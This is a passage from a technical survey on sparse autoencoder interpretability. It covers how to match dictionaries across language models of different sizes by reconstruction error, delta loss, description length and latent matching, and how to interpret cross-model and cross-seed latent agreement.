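None of these experiments measures how the number of active concepts changes with model size. The estimates are about 200 for both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B, but the models' hidden sizes, 2,048 and 2,304, are too similar for this to show that $k$ should stay the same across model sizes. If the number of active concepts scaled in proportion to hidden size, Gemma's estimate would predict 178 for Llama, and the estimator is too imprecise to distinguish 178 from 200. The joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted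 for error, width and $k$ doesn't establish how the number changes either, because it predicts reconstruction error, which can favor the wrong latents.

A better test would use two models from one family with very different hidden sizes, such as Pythia-70m at 512 and Pythia-6.9B at 4,096. If the number of active concepts doesn't depend on hidden size, the bend in $c_{\text{dec}}$ should come at about the same L0 in both. If it grows in proportion to hidden size, the bend should come at about eight times the L0 in the larger model. Even an imprecise estimator could detect an eightfold difference. Repeating the test at two or more dictionary widths would show whether the difference came from the models or from how much of each model the dictionaries could represent.

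## Matching dictionaries by reconstruction quality

A researcher can also choose a reconstruction error first and then look for a width and L0 that produce it in each model. Suppose the small model's dictionary leaves 10 percent of the variance unexplained and the large model's leaves 30 percent. A concept that seems to be missing from the large model may be in the unexplained 30 percent. Matching the errors solves this problem only if the unexplained part contains the same kind of information in both models.

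### A formula for the error

To reach a target error, a researcher needs to know how the error depends on width and sparsity. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to dictionaries trained on GPT-4:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k).$$

$L$ is an FVU, though one measured after rescaling every activation to the same length. In the first exponential, the fit puts $\alpha$ at −0.50, $\beta_k$ at 0.26, $\beta_n$ at −0.017 and $\gamma$ at −0.042. In the second, $\zeta$ is −1.32 and $\eta$ is −0.085. With these constants filled in, the formula becomes

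$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the error that extra latents can remove. Its exponent grows with $k$, so width helps more when more latents are active. Doubling the width removes 11 percent of this term at $k = 32$ and 14 percent at $k = 128$. The factor $k^{0.26}$ grows with $k$, but the term as a whole still shrinks as $k$ rises in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents. The second term is a floor that doesn't depend on width and falls only slowly as $k$ rises.

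| k | n | Removable error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

For a dictionary with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, increasing the width eightfold lowers the reconstruction error less than increasing $k$ fourfold. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in GPT-2, where they measured the error outside the single direction that holds most of the variance. Doubling the width lowered this error by 12 percent, and doubling $k$ by 24 percent.

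Very different dictionaries can therefore have the same error. The formula predicts that about 2.4 million latents at $k = 32$ reconstruct GPT-4's activations as well as 131,072 latents at $k = 128$. The wider dictionary has almost 19 times as many latents, and probably many more split and composite ones. Anyone who matches on error therefore still needs a second rule to set either width or L0.

Under the formula, the floor also makes some targets unreachable at any width, such as an error below 0.20 at $k = 32$. But the floor can't be a strict limit, because the formula gives an error of 0.27 even for an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, which could reconstruct perfectly.

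For this reason, Gao and colleagues didn't expect to find a floor, but including one substantially improved the fit. They suspect that part of each activation has little structure and that dictionaries learn this part very slowly. In a test on pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with width $n$ as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2's activations. Doubling the width removed less than 3 percent of the error on noise and about 16 percent on GPT-2. Over the widths that anyone can train, an error that falls as slowly as it did on noise would look much like a floor.

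### How far the formula applies

The constants describe one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, and only values of $k$ that are small compared with the hidden size. In GPT-2 small, which has a hidden size of 768, the trends no longer held at $k = 512$. Many latents were then active very often, and width had much less effect on the error.

The formula's constants are quite different for other dictionaries. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the formula to predict the error when only some of a dictionary's latents are in use, and fits it to TopK dictionaries with 16K to 65K latents. With all latents in use, its constants imply a width exponent of about 0.12 at $k = 128$, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4 at the same $k$. At $k = 32$, the exponent is close to zero, so extra width would hardly reduce the error.

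The constants also change with depth. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the formula without a floor to each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope. In both models, width helped least in the middle layers, and its benefit then grew until about five-sixths of the depth. At that point, the exponent at $k = 50$ was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18. Gao and colleagues may therefore have chosen a depth where width helps more than usual.

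Zaher and colleagues explain the differences between layers by the shape of the activations. If a layer's activations lie on a curved surface, a dictionary has to approximate it with flat pieces. One measure of curvature accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the exponent across the 9B model's 42 layers. But the fits had only two widths for most layers, and the narrower dictionaries had half as much training data, which probably makes width look more helpful than it is.

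They also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as width increased, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. If the layers being compared differ in geometry, two models could therefore need different dictionary widths to reach the same error, even if they represent the same number of concepts.

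### Larger models need more latents

Gao and colleagues compared models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. They found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error at $k = 32$. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the width reduced the error less.

Because error falls more slowly with dictionary width in the larger model, no fixed ratio of widths keeps the two models' errors matched. Suppose both models have the same error at 16,384 latents, and the error then falls with the number of latents $n$ as $n^{-0.20}$ in the small model and $n^{-0.15}$ in the large one. To halve the error, the small model's dictionary has to become 32 times as wide and the large model's about 102 times. The large model's dictionary is then about 3.2 times as wide as the small model's. A rule such as "four times the hidden size, four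 times the latents" could match the errors at only one target.

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found a similar effect in another model family. They trained dictionaries with 32K latents and $k = 32$ near the middle of three Qwen3 models. The dictionary for the 1.7B model left 20 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 26 percent for the 8B model.

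Their results also show how a match can become impossible. For layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B at $k = 32$, they fitted a formula in which explained variance approaches a ceiling of 76 percent as width and training data increase. The Qwen3-1.7B dictionary explains almost 80 percent, so if the fitted ceiling is right, no Llama dictionary with $k = 32$ could match it, however wide. Allowing more active latents would help. A Llama dictionary with 32K latents and an L0 of about 100 explained 76 percent, which equals the fitted ceiling for $k = 32$.

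*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports lower error in larger models, which seems to contradict these findings, but it attributes the result to a difference in sparsity. It compares released dictionaries for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and the latents in the Gemma dictionary were active more than 100 times as often as those in the Pythia one.

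It isn't clear why larger models need more latents. They may represent more concepts in total, have more concepts active on each token, or contain more structure that a sparse list of directions can't capture. Only the first explanation would justify treating the extra width as a count of extra concepts. Gao et al. and Koriagin et al. both kept $k$ the same for every model size, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

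### Errors at different widths are not on equal terms

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary can carry more information with the same number of active latents. Identifying one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, and identifying one out of 1,048,576 takes 20. At $k = 32$, the choice of latents can therefore carry up to 96 more bits per token in the wider dictionary, so its lower error doesn't show that its latents are better. The warning applies to matched comparisons, which usually give the larger model the wider dictionary.

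Training length also complicates matching. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving and found that the number of tokens required grew with dictionary width $n$ as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. A dictionary eight times as wide therefore needs 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens, but its average latent still gets less than half as many training examples. They note that this trend can't continue forever, since the examples per latent would approach zero.

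If both dictionaries get the same amount of training, the wider one may finish further from the lowest error it can reach. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on Llama, doubling training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised explained variance from 71.1 to 72.0 percent for a dictionary with 128K latents, but only from 65.2 to 65.3 percent for one with 16K. A researcher who matched errors after the shorter training would choose too wide a dictionary for the large model, using extra width to make up for too little training.

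Variety in the training data also matters. Koriagin and colleagues varied the number of different activations a dictionary was trained on while keeping the number of training steps fixed. At the longest training length, a dictionary with 16K latents needed about 20 million different activations to come close to its best result, and one with 128K needed about 160 million. Repeating a smaller set of activations did not work as well.

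### Latents that tile a single concept

Two dictionaries fairly matched on error may still cover different numbers of concepts. Some concepts may need several dimensions. The time of year, for instance, could form a circle in activation space, with each date at a different point. Researchers call such a shape a *feature manifold*. A dictionary can represent the circle roughly with a few latents or more precisely with dozens, each active on a short arc.

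Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when this tiling would use up latents that could have represented other concepts. In their model, concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave it with a loss of $L_i(n_i)$. Training divides up the $n$ available latents to minimize the total loss,

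$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = n.$$

If every concept is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, so a dictionary with $n$ latents learns the $n$ most common concepts. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$.

Now suppose that every concept is a manifold, and that the loss on it falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. What happens depends on which exponent is larger:

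| Case | Total loss falls as | Concepts found grow as |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | $n^{-\alpha}$ | $n$ |
| β < α | $n^{-\beta}$ | $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

When $\beta$ is smaller, adding latents to common manifolds continues to reduce the loss more than using them for rare concepts, so the dictionary finds rare concepts only at larger widths. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 6.3 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and all others were single directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

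The error falls as a power of the width in both cases, so a plot of error against width wouldn't reveal the tiling. If the large model has more manifolds than the small one, a researcher who widens the large model's dictionary until the errors match may be adding mostly tiles. A count of latents would then greatly overstate the number of concepts in the large model.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in language models, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ there. They found tiling when they trained dictionaries on points around a circle. But when the distance from the center also varied, as it would for a concept with varying strength, the dictionaries stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. If real manifolds are like that, tiling may not be much of a problem. Heavy tiling of a low-dimensional manifold should produce groups of latents with nearly identical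 directions, so looking for such groups is one possible check.

L0 also affects how a dictionary represents manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes tests of 512-latent dictionaries on artificial mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. Near $k = 4$, a small group of latents spanned each manifold. At higher $k$, many redundant latents fired at each point and became less specific. Raising $k$ in the larger model to match the smaller model's error could therefore change how many latents represent each manifold.

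### What the remaining error consists of

The unexplained part may also differ in kind. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 released dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error vector, using 150,000 activations for fitting and another 97,000 for testing.

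The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary, so the errors were not just random noise. Engels and colleagues call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They infer that concepts the dictionary hasn't yet learned are mostly in the linear part of the error. To support this, they trained new dictionaries on each kind of error separately, and the one for nonlinear error reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable latents. The nonlinear part still contributed to the rise in the model's prediction loss, roughly in proportion to its size.

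Suppose a small model's dictionary and a large model's dictionary both have an FVU of 0.25. For the small model's dictionary, 0.05 of this is linear error and 0.20 is nonlinear. For the large model's, 0.15 is linear and 0.10 is nonlinear, so it is probably missing more learnable concepts. Fitting the linear map in both models would show the difference in linear error and takes little compute. However, linear error doesn't measure how many concepts are missing, because one strong concept can contribute as much error as many weak ones.

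Engels and colleagues also found that wide dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones. If the difficult tokens differ between a small and a large model, their dictionaries could have equal average errors even though one fails on code and the other on dialogue. Breaking the error down by type of text would show this.

### Very large activations can reverse the order of models

A few enormous activation values can put most of the variance along one direction and make FVU look very low, as the first section described. Delisle and Tan's results for the Pythia models show how this affects a comparison across sizes. They trained TopK dictionaries on each model's middle layer, with four latents per dimension and $k = 64$.

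| Subject model | Latents | Share of variance in the main direction | FVU | FVU outside that direction | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.284 | 0.238 |

The smallest model's dictionary has the highest ordinary FVU but the lowest error outside the main direction, where error rises steadily with model size. A researcher who matched the 160M and 1.4B dictionaries on ordinary FVU (0.010 and 0.009) would be comparing dictionaries that leave 15 and 23 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

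The rise with size fits the findings on GPT-4 and Qwen3, but training data may explain some of it. Every dictionary was trained on the same 5 million activations, repeated about 16 times. In Koriagin and colleagues' shortest training runs, a dictionary with 16K latents needed about 8 million distinct activations to come close to its best result. The Pythia-6.9B dictionary also has 16K latents, so it may have needed more data than it got, whereas the Pythia-70M one is only an eighth as wide.

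Rescaling every activation to the same length removes most of the distortion. In one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, rescaling reduced the ratio of FVU outside the main direction to total FVU from 10.9 to 1.03. Gao and colleagues rescaled their activations this way, so very large values probably don't explain their finding that larger models need more latents.

The ratio varies a lot across released suites. Its median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen-Scope median fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the roughly 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, as the Qwen team had done in training. Matching dictionaries by FVU therefore requires checking how each suite treats activations with extreme lengths, or measuring the error outside the main direction in both models.

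### Matching the damage to predictions

Delta loss avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how the variance is distributed. Matching delta loss means both models lose the same amount of predictive accuracy.

Within a single model at a fixed L0, delta loss and reconstruction error lead to much the same conclusions. Gao and colleagues found that one is a simple power-law function of the other as the dictionary gets wider. The Pythia results show that this agreement doesn't hold between models. Pythia-1.4B has the lowest delta loss of the four, although two smaller models have lower reconstruction error outside the main direction.

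The same delta loss also matters more in a larger model, because further increases in size reduce loss by less. On Delisle and Tan's test text, prediction loss is 2.967 for Pythia-6.9B and 3.190 for Pythia-1.4B. Inserting the dictionary raises the 6.9B model's loss to 3.205, slightly worse than the 1.4B model without a dictionary. The 160M model's loss rises from 3.953 to 4.112 but stays far below the 70M model's 4.540. The 6.9B model's delta loss is only 1.5 times the 160M model's, yet it cancels the entire improvement from a fivefold increase in size.

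A dictionary can also have a low delta loss while missing concepts that rarely affect the next token. Delta loss depends on the position in the text and on the layer, too. In GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the first token was the easiest to reconstruct in most layers, but replacing its activations with the reconstruction increased the loss the most, probably because later tokens depend on it. Delta loss also rose toward the end of the model, even in the last layers, where the reconstruction error fell. Comparing layers at different relative depths could therefore produce a difference in delta loss unrelated to model size.

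### Expressing the damage as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer to express the damage as the amount of pretraining compute that would produce an equally good model. The first section's figure of a tenth of GPT-4's compute is an example. Reconstructions matched on this measure preserve the same share of what pretraining achieved.

The conversion needs a curve of loss against compute. Suppose the loss is $E + c\,C^{-a}$, where $C$ is the compute and $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If the model's loss is $R$ above $E$ and the dictionary adds a delta loss of $\Delta$, the share of compute that remains is

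$$r = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/a}.$$

With $a = 0.15$, a model with $R = 2$ and a delta loss of 0.1 keeps 72 percent of its compute. A model with $R = 1$, which would take about 100 times as much compute to train, keeps only 53 percent at the same delta loss. The same delta loss is therefore much more serious in the larger model, which would need a better dictionary to match the smaller model's compute share.

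This makes the measure fairer than raw delta loss, but harder to use. The curve has to come from models with the same architecture, training text and tokenizer, and few open model families have enough sizes to draw it well. The result is also sensitive to $a$ and $E$, which are uncertain. Two models that each keep half of their compute may also have lost different abilities. For example, the small one may have lost some grammar and the large one its knowledge of rare facts. A study of that knowledge would need to check separately that the larger model still has it.

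### Matching the length of the description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to somebody else. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits. For each token, the sender has to name the active latents and give their strengths, which takes at most about

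$$\text{L0} \cdot (B + \log_2 n)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits used for each strength. Sending the dictionary itself also takes bits, but they leave this out because it happens only once.

The paper applies the formula to a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and $B = 7$, and gets 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, the paper gives 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, although its formula gives only about 2,006. With either figure, the ordinary dictionary has the shortest description. The comparison favors it somewhat, because it explains only 93 percent of the variance while the other two lose nothing.

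The method worked well on images of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal error, narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments, while wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share.

Counting bits can also discourage the composite latents that training for sparsity favors. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10 percent of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each concept, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The figures below are the minimum bits needed per token if the receiver knows how often each latent fires.

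| Both concepts present on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Using three latents always lowers L0, but it lowers the number of bits only when the concepts occur together often enough to justify the combined latent.

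Matching dictionaries across model sizes by description length has most of the same drawbacks as using one L0 for every model size. Description length depends on the logarithm of the width, so going from 16K to 1M latents raises the description length per active latent only from 21 to 27 bits. Dictionaries with equal description lengths will therefore have similar L0s.

The formula can also favor a very low L0. The two GPT-4 dictionaries with equal predicted error would take about 3,070 bits at $k = 128$ and 900 bits at $k = 32$, so the formula favors the second, even though a low L0 may force correlated concepts into the same latents. Because the method compares only dictionaries with equal error, any problem with how that error was measured also affects the comparison.

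### Comparing whole curves

A researcher can train dictionaries at several L0s on each model and plot the error or delta loss against L0, instead of matching at one point. The plot shows how much worse one model's reconstruction is at the same L0, and how many more active latents it needs for the same error. Unlike a single match, it also shows whether these differences change along the curves.

The curves still depend on width, so each model needs curves at two or more widths. Otherwise the comparison rests on an unexplained choice of width, as it does with a single pair of dictionaries. The result also depends on the horizontal axis. If two models with hidden sizes of 2,048 and 4,096 both reach an error of 0.34 at an L0 of 128, they look identical when plotted against L0. But the larger model looks twice as efficient when L0 is plotted as a share of hidden size, because it needs 3.1 percent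 and the smaller one needs 6.3 percent. If the larger model is worse on one axis and better on the other, the data don't support a general statement about which model is easier to reconstruct.

Varying $k$ after training one dictionary does not replace training a separate dictionary for each $k$. Gao and colleagues found that as $k$ increases, a TopK dictionary's error falls until $k$ is slightly above its training value, then rises substantially. They largely fixed this by adding a second loss term computed at four times the training $k$, but this slightly increased the error at the training $k$ itself.

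Suites with many L0s per layer make the method more practical. Gemma Scope's L0s don't line up across models, so Zaher and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the available dictionaries at each width and read off the error at a common L0. The same approach would let a researcher compare Gemma 2 2B and 9B at any L0 that both sets of dictionaries cover.

A lower curve doesn't prove that the latents are better. If low L0 mixes concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, the dictionaries may be least reliable at the left end of each curve. The curves are most useful for finding settings at which two models' activations are reconstructed about equally well, and for ruling out comparisons in which one model's are clearly reconstructed worse.

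## Matching latents between dictionaries and between models

Two dictionaries can reconstruct their models' activations equally well and still contain different latents. To learn what a small and a large model have in common, a researcher has to pair the latents of separate dictionaries or train one dictionary on both models, and the result depends on how the pairing or training is done.

### Comparing directions, activations or explanations

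Within one model, researchers usually compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions and count a pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7. Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of matched latents in their Pythia-70m dictionaries and found a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens. The median correlation between each latent and its second-best match was at most 0.03.

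Cosine similarity between latent directions can't be used to match latents across models. A latent's direction has 1,152 entries in Gemma 3 1B and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B, so the cosine similarity between them isn't defined. It can be computed between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both have a hidden size of 2,048, but there is no reason for a given dimension to mean the same thing in both models.

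The usual alternative is to run the same text through both models and correlate the latents' activations token by token. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, using models that split text into the same tokens. When the tokenizers differ, researchers have to align the tokens first, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

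Correlations are unreliable for latents that rarely fire in the sample. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, whose dictionaries had 32,768 latents. With $k = 16$, the average latent fires about 15 times in that sample, and many fire less often. Two latents that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 whatever they represent. But Lan and colleagues got similar results with 90,000 tokens, so the small sample may not have affected their overall scores much.

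Researchers can also match latents between any two models by their explanations. But latents with the same explanation can fire on different words, as in the "starts with S" example. Lan and colleagues paired latents by meaning alone, which worked well in some examples but not in others.

### One-to-one and many-to-one matching

Suppose a small model's dictionary has latents for "season", "negation" and "French". The large model's wider dictionary splits "season" into "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter", and also has latents for "negation" and "French". Each season word makes up 1 percent of tokens, and every latent has the same strength whenever it fires.

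"Negation" and "French" each have a correlation of 1 with their counterparts. The correlation between "season" and "spring" is 0.49, because "season" also fires on the other three words. When a rare latent splits into $m$ equally common parts, its correlation with each part is about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Cosine similarity can fall in the same way. For example, four perpendicular directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to their average.

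Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another latent, while one-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner.

| Rule | Cutoff | Small-model latents matched | Large-model latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one | 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| One-to-one | 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Many-to-one, then drop latents that share a partner | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
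| Either rule | 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |

One-to-one matching makes the large model appear to have three concepts that the small model lacks, while many-to-one matching shows no difference. Neither result shows whether the small model distinguishes the seasons, because its dictionary may be too narrow to have a latent for each one.

The choice of rule matters much less when both dictionaries come from the same model and have equal width. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the sets of matched latents selected by the two rules overlapped by 98 percent. When the widths differ, one-to-one matching must leave some of the wider dictionary's latents unmatched, at least three-quarters of them if the widths are 16K and 64K.

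### Lan and colleagues' comparison across models

Lan and colleagues asked whether latents that match across two models are also arranged in similar ways. If so, when the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, the matching latents should be close together in the other. The models might then organize concepts similarly even though their individual directions aren't comparable.

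The study compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. It also compared the base and instruct versions of two Gemma models. Both dictionaries had 32,768 latents in the main Pythia comparison and 16,384 in the Gemma comparisons. The Llama dictionaries had 65,536 and 32,768 latents.

They paired each latent with its most correlated partner, then dropped latents that fired most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding. They kept a pair only if its two latents had a word in common among their five strongest examples, their correlation was at least 0.1, and no other latent had the same partner. About 20 percent of pairs typically remained.

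They then scored the remaining pairs with two measures that allow for different hidden sizes:

- *SVCCA* (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each model's directions to their main axes of variation. It then finds combinations of axes that correlate most strongly between the models across the paired latents, and averages these correlations.
- *RSA* (representational similarity analysis) takes the distances between latents within each model and measures whether latents that are far apart in one model have partners that are far apart in the other.

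As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random and computed the scores again.

| Comparison | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | typically 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and instruct | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 2 and 3 | about 10% | 0.35 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | – | – |

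Apart from each model's first layer, almost all comparisons scored well above the shuffled baseline, and the middle layers scored highest. RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores, so the latents' exact distances matched less closely. The matching rule had a large effect on the Pythia score in the table, which was only 0.03 before Lan and colleagues removed pairs that shared a partner.

The matched latents seem to have related arrangements in different models, but this doesn't show how many latents the models share. The scores cover only pairs that passed the filters, so they can be high even if four-fifths of the latents have no good match.

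The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat. Beating it shows that the correct pairing is better than a random one, but not how close the score is to what two dictionaries for the same model would achieve. Lan and colleagues trained two Pythia-70m dictionaries with different random seeds, and the average SVCCA score between them at matching layers was only 0.38. Two such dictionaries for a one-layer model trained on children's stories scored 0.94. The score of 0.70 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B falls between these figures, so it is hard to interpret without a seed comparison for Gemma.

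Lan and colleagues found no noticeable trend with width. They compared 16K latents for Pythia-70m with 24K for Pythia-160m, and then 32K with 49K. The expansion factors were equal within each comparison, at about 32 in the first and 64 in the second. They also compared different widths within Pythia-70m. These results are weak evidence that width doesn't matter, because the dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, typically only 2 to 4 percent of latent pairs passed the filters, and extra width could add thousands of unmatched latents without changing the score.

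### How well one model matches itself

The seed baseline shows how much of a mismatch could come from training alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with decoder directions and once with encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in both matchings.

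Gerasimov and colleagues measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated a *reappearance probability*, the share of the other 95 dictionaries that had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a dictionary of only 15 latents for a 7B reasoning model.

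| Subject model | Width | What counts as agreement | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one partner in another run | 93% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Counterpart in another run, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| GPT-2, same dictionaries | 16,384 | Counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |

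A comparison between one small-model dictionary and one large-model dictionary should use the 75 percent figure from the two GPT-2 rows, because that figure also describes two dictionaries at a time. The 52 percent figure uses a different definition and would make the cross-model match look too good.

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agreed less when they were wider or had a higher $k$. Dictionaries for Llama also agreed less than those for the smaller models at the same expansion factor. If this holds generally, a large model's latents would be harder to match even between two dictionaries for that same model. Gerasimov and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. The table gives the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs.

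| Subject model | Layer | 16K latents | 32K latents | 64K latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

At these layers, Gemma's latents were more stable than GPT-2's at every width, although Gemma is the larger model. In Pythia, wider dictionaries were more stable at layer 4 but much less stable at layer 7 once they reached 64K latents. There is no simple correction for width, so researchers need to measure the baseline at the layer and width they use.

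The training method has a similarly large effect. On GPT-2, 81 percent of latents were stable in a ReLU dictionary trained with an L1 penalty (L0 of 62), compared with 52 percent in a TopK dictionary (L0 of 64). The L1 dictionary explained less of the variance, so its higher stability doesn't make it better overall.

### Training data and unmatched latents

A dictionary can achieve good reconstruction long before its latents become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2 percent of latents passed a strict matching test, compared with 29 percent after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data already reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token one. If the large model's dictionary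 needs more data than the small model's, matching the two on reconstruction error may not make their latents equally reproducible.

More data may not remove the disagreement completely. Ghosh and colleagues proved that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge to the same latents if several conditions hold, including that the training objective has a unique best set of latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of latents that almost never reappeared leveled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

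Unstable latents from different runs may represent the same information along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries reliably recovered the other 80. They also found the plane, but a latent within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

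This could also affect comparisons between models. A latent with no partner in the large model may represent something the large model lacks, or the large model's dictionary may divide up the same information differently. Unstable latents may not affect a comparison much, because they fired less than half as often as stable ones and removing them had little effect on predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

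Checking stability can also reveal problems that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had accurate explanations, but few reappeared across runs. Good, similar explanations for latents in two models are therefore stronger evidence of a common concept when both latents also recur across seeds.

### Reading a cross-size match rate

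A simplified calculation gives a limit on how well two models can match. Suppose that concept $i$ gets a latent in a share $p_i$ of training runs on the small model and a share $q_i$ on the large one. Both dictionaries have $n$ latents, each for a different concept. The expected match rates are then

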